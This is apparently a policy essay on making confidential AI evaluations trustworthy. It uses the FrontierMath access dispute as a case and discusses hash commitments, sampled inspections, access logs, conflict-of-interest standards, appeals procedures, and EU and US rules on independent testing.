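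Several readers answered that training was not the main worry. Even under a promise not to train on the problems, OpenAI could score every experimental version of a model on them, which allows adaptive overfitting. No other developer had the same opportunity.

Besiroglu's reply also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that this set was still in development. The Decoder reported that Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. In its later clarification, Epoch described a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. It also promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about funding and access.

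That is an improvement, but a small test can catch only large exaggerations. For a model that solves about 25% of the problems, a score on 50 problems has a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

The arrangement also wouldn't work for safety prompts. Hiding the solution to a hard mathematics problem protects the test because someone who reads the problem still has to solve it. But a developer who reads a harmful request usually knows at once that the model should refuse it, and if the request belongs to a withheld category, the developer now knows what that category is.

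Secrecy also helped errors survive. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. The results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch promises to sell this access to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive deals.

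### Committing to the hidden set before the test

A custodian that publishes hashes before a test, to prove later that it didn't change its material, can combine them into a single value. Suppose it holds four withheld categories, the third of which is manipulative selling. It could proceed like this:

1. It puts each category in its own file, with the definition, the prompts, the harmless requests, the grading rule and 32 random hexadecimal digits.
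2. It computes a hash of each file with a standard function $H$, such as SHA-256, which gives $h_1$ to $h_4$.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes them again:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

4. On 1 March it sends $R$, a string of 64 characters, to every developer and to a public archive, so that it can't quietly replace it.
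5. The developers fix their versions on 10 March, and the evaluator tests them on 15 March.
6. In September, once developers have had time to repair the failures, the custodian publishes the third file together with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$.

Anyone can now hash the file to get $h_3$, join it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, join that with $h_{12}$, and see whether the result is $R$. If the custodian had changed one letter in a prompt after 1 March, the result would be different. The other three categories stay secret. Each file includes random digits with about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, so developers can't confirm a guess about a category.

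If a retired file is too dangerous to publish, an approved reviewer can repeat the calculation in private and announce only whether it matched.

A matching hash proves that the file existed on 1 March and hasn't changed since, but not that nobody else had a copy. If Epoch had published hashes of all 300 commissioned FrontierMath problems in advance, they would still have matched even though OpenAI had the problems and solutions. A match also can't show that the prompts are fair or that the grading rule is correct.

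The published value also doesn't prove that the evaluator used the file. The evaluator might have run other prompts, or only some of those in the file. In a secure enclave like the one in the August 2026 pilot, the software could close this gap by recording the hash of the file it loads. A dishonest custodian could also prepare several sets, publish a value for each and later reveal only the set with convenient results. The rules should therefore allow one numbered value per round of testing and set a date by which the custodian must reveal the matching set.

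### Inspections and access logs

A second organization can inspect a sample of the secret material without publishing it. The inspector should draw the prompts at random after the custodian has published $R$, so the custodian can't prepare a clean selection. If each prompt has its own hash, the custodian can prove that a prompt belongs to a committed set of 12,000 by supplying about 14 other hashes. The inspector then checks that each prompt fits its category, the grading rule works on real answers, and the sample contains no near-copies.

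If a share $d$ of the prompts is faulty, the chance that a random sample of $m$ contains at least one faulty prompt is

$$1-(1-d)^m$$

If 5% of prompts are faulty, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty prompt. At FrontierMath's fault rate of 42%, a sample of six problems would have been enough, provided the inspector could recognize a wrong answer to a research problem.

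Showing an inspector 59 of 12,000 prompts reveals little if the categories are public. But even one prompt from a withheld category reveals that category to the inspector, so inspectors need the same restrictions as the custodian's own staff.

In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It could take on such inspections, though not of Epoch's own tests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests research centres that could assess the government's classified benchmarks. One is MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which ran the intrusion-detection tests of the 1990s.

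Inspectors can also review access logs, which record who opened each file, when and for what purpose. The custodian should send each entry to the inspector immediately, so that the custodian can't delete incriminating entries later. If a new model then does suspiciously well on one set of prompts, the inspector can check who had opened them. But the log won't show whether someone discussed the prompts or photographed a screen. It also doesn't cover copies outside the custodian's systems. OpenAI, for example, could have opened its copy of FrontierMath many times without Epoch having any record of it.

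### Conflict-of-interest rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organizations, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR and AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in the double-blind pilot, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

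Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. For example, its question about employment covers whether evaluators work for the tested company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they did so recently or are about to. The journal PNAS asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer to AEF-1's question was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR evidently did not hide the talks. The case shows that the question is too narrow, but it is not evidence that the evaluator was biased.

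AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar an evaluator controlled by one company from testing that company's competitor. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an assessor in November 2026. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Guidelines in American cardiology are stricter. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

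Such ties are common. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds that several forum members share board members and staff, and traces much of their money to effective altruism, a movement that funds research on AI risks. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One lead investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well qualified to test models.

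That is a fair defence of hiring them, since few other people have the skills. Disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias in an evaluator's judgement, but it doesn't stop someone who has read a withheld category from taking that knowledge to a new employer, even without any ill will. A custodian should therefore ask people with access not to work on a developer's safeguards until the category is retired. Most such agreements are unenforceable in California, where many AI companies are based, so if someone leaves for a developer there, the custodian should treat the category as known and replace it.

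### Appeals over prompts the developer can't see

A developer that disagrees with a score can't easily contest it, because it doesn't know which prompts its system failed. A neutral reviewer can look at them on its behalf:

1. The developer states which score it disputes and why, for example because its own tests gave a much better result.
2. Both sides agree on a reviewer with no stake in either, who signs a confidentiality agreement.
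3. The custodian gives the reviewer the published standard, the failed prompts and the system's answers. It mixes in answers from other systems and removes all names.
4. The reviewer grades the answers again without seeing the original verdicts. The material includes a random sample of answers that passed.
5. The developer learns the corrected score and the number of verdicts that changed, but not the prompts.
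6. If the grading rule was at fault, the custodian corrects every other system's score too.

If the appeal also covers answers that passed, it can raise the violation rate as well as lower it. Suppose a system gave violating answers to 60 of 400 prompts, or 15%, and the reviewer overturns 14 of those verdicts. The violation rate falls to 11.5%. But if the reviewer also finds two missed violations in a random sample of 85 of the 340 passed answers, there are probably about eight among all 340, and the best estimate is 13.5%.

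The reviewer should also be able to rule that a category doesn't follow from the general standard. The evaluator would then drop that category from every company's grade.

### What law and official guidance require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't require an outsider to do this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to also having qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

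The code also partly protects outside evaluators' material. Signatories may store and analyse the prompts and answers from these evaluators' tests only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they may not train on them without permission. This comes closest to a rule on confidential tests, but a developer can still read the prompts, which is enough to reveal a withheld category. The code also focuses on dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a test of milder harms may fall outside it.

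American rules require less. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The unpublished federal framework for frontier models is voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that arrangements like these depend only on the companies' goodwill.

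None of these rules requires a company to be tested on material it has never seen, so contracts decide who may read a hidden set. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree before a review on access, information handling, conflicts of interest and protection from lawsuits. The public rarely sees such contracts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) judged evaluators' independence from outward signs because the terms of proprietary contracts were undisclosed. A custodian could publish at least the clauses that mattered in the FrontierMath case, which cover who owns the prompts, who may read them, and whether the custodian may name the company that pays.
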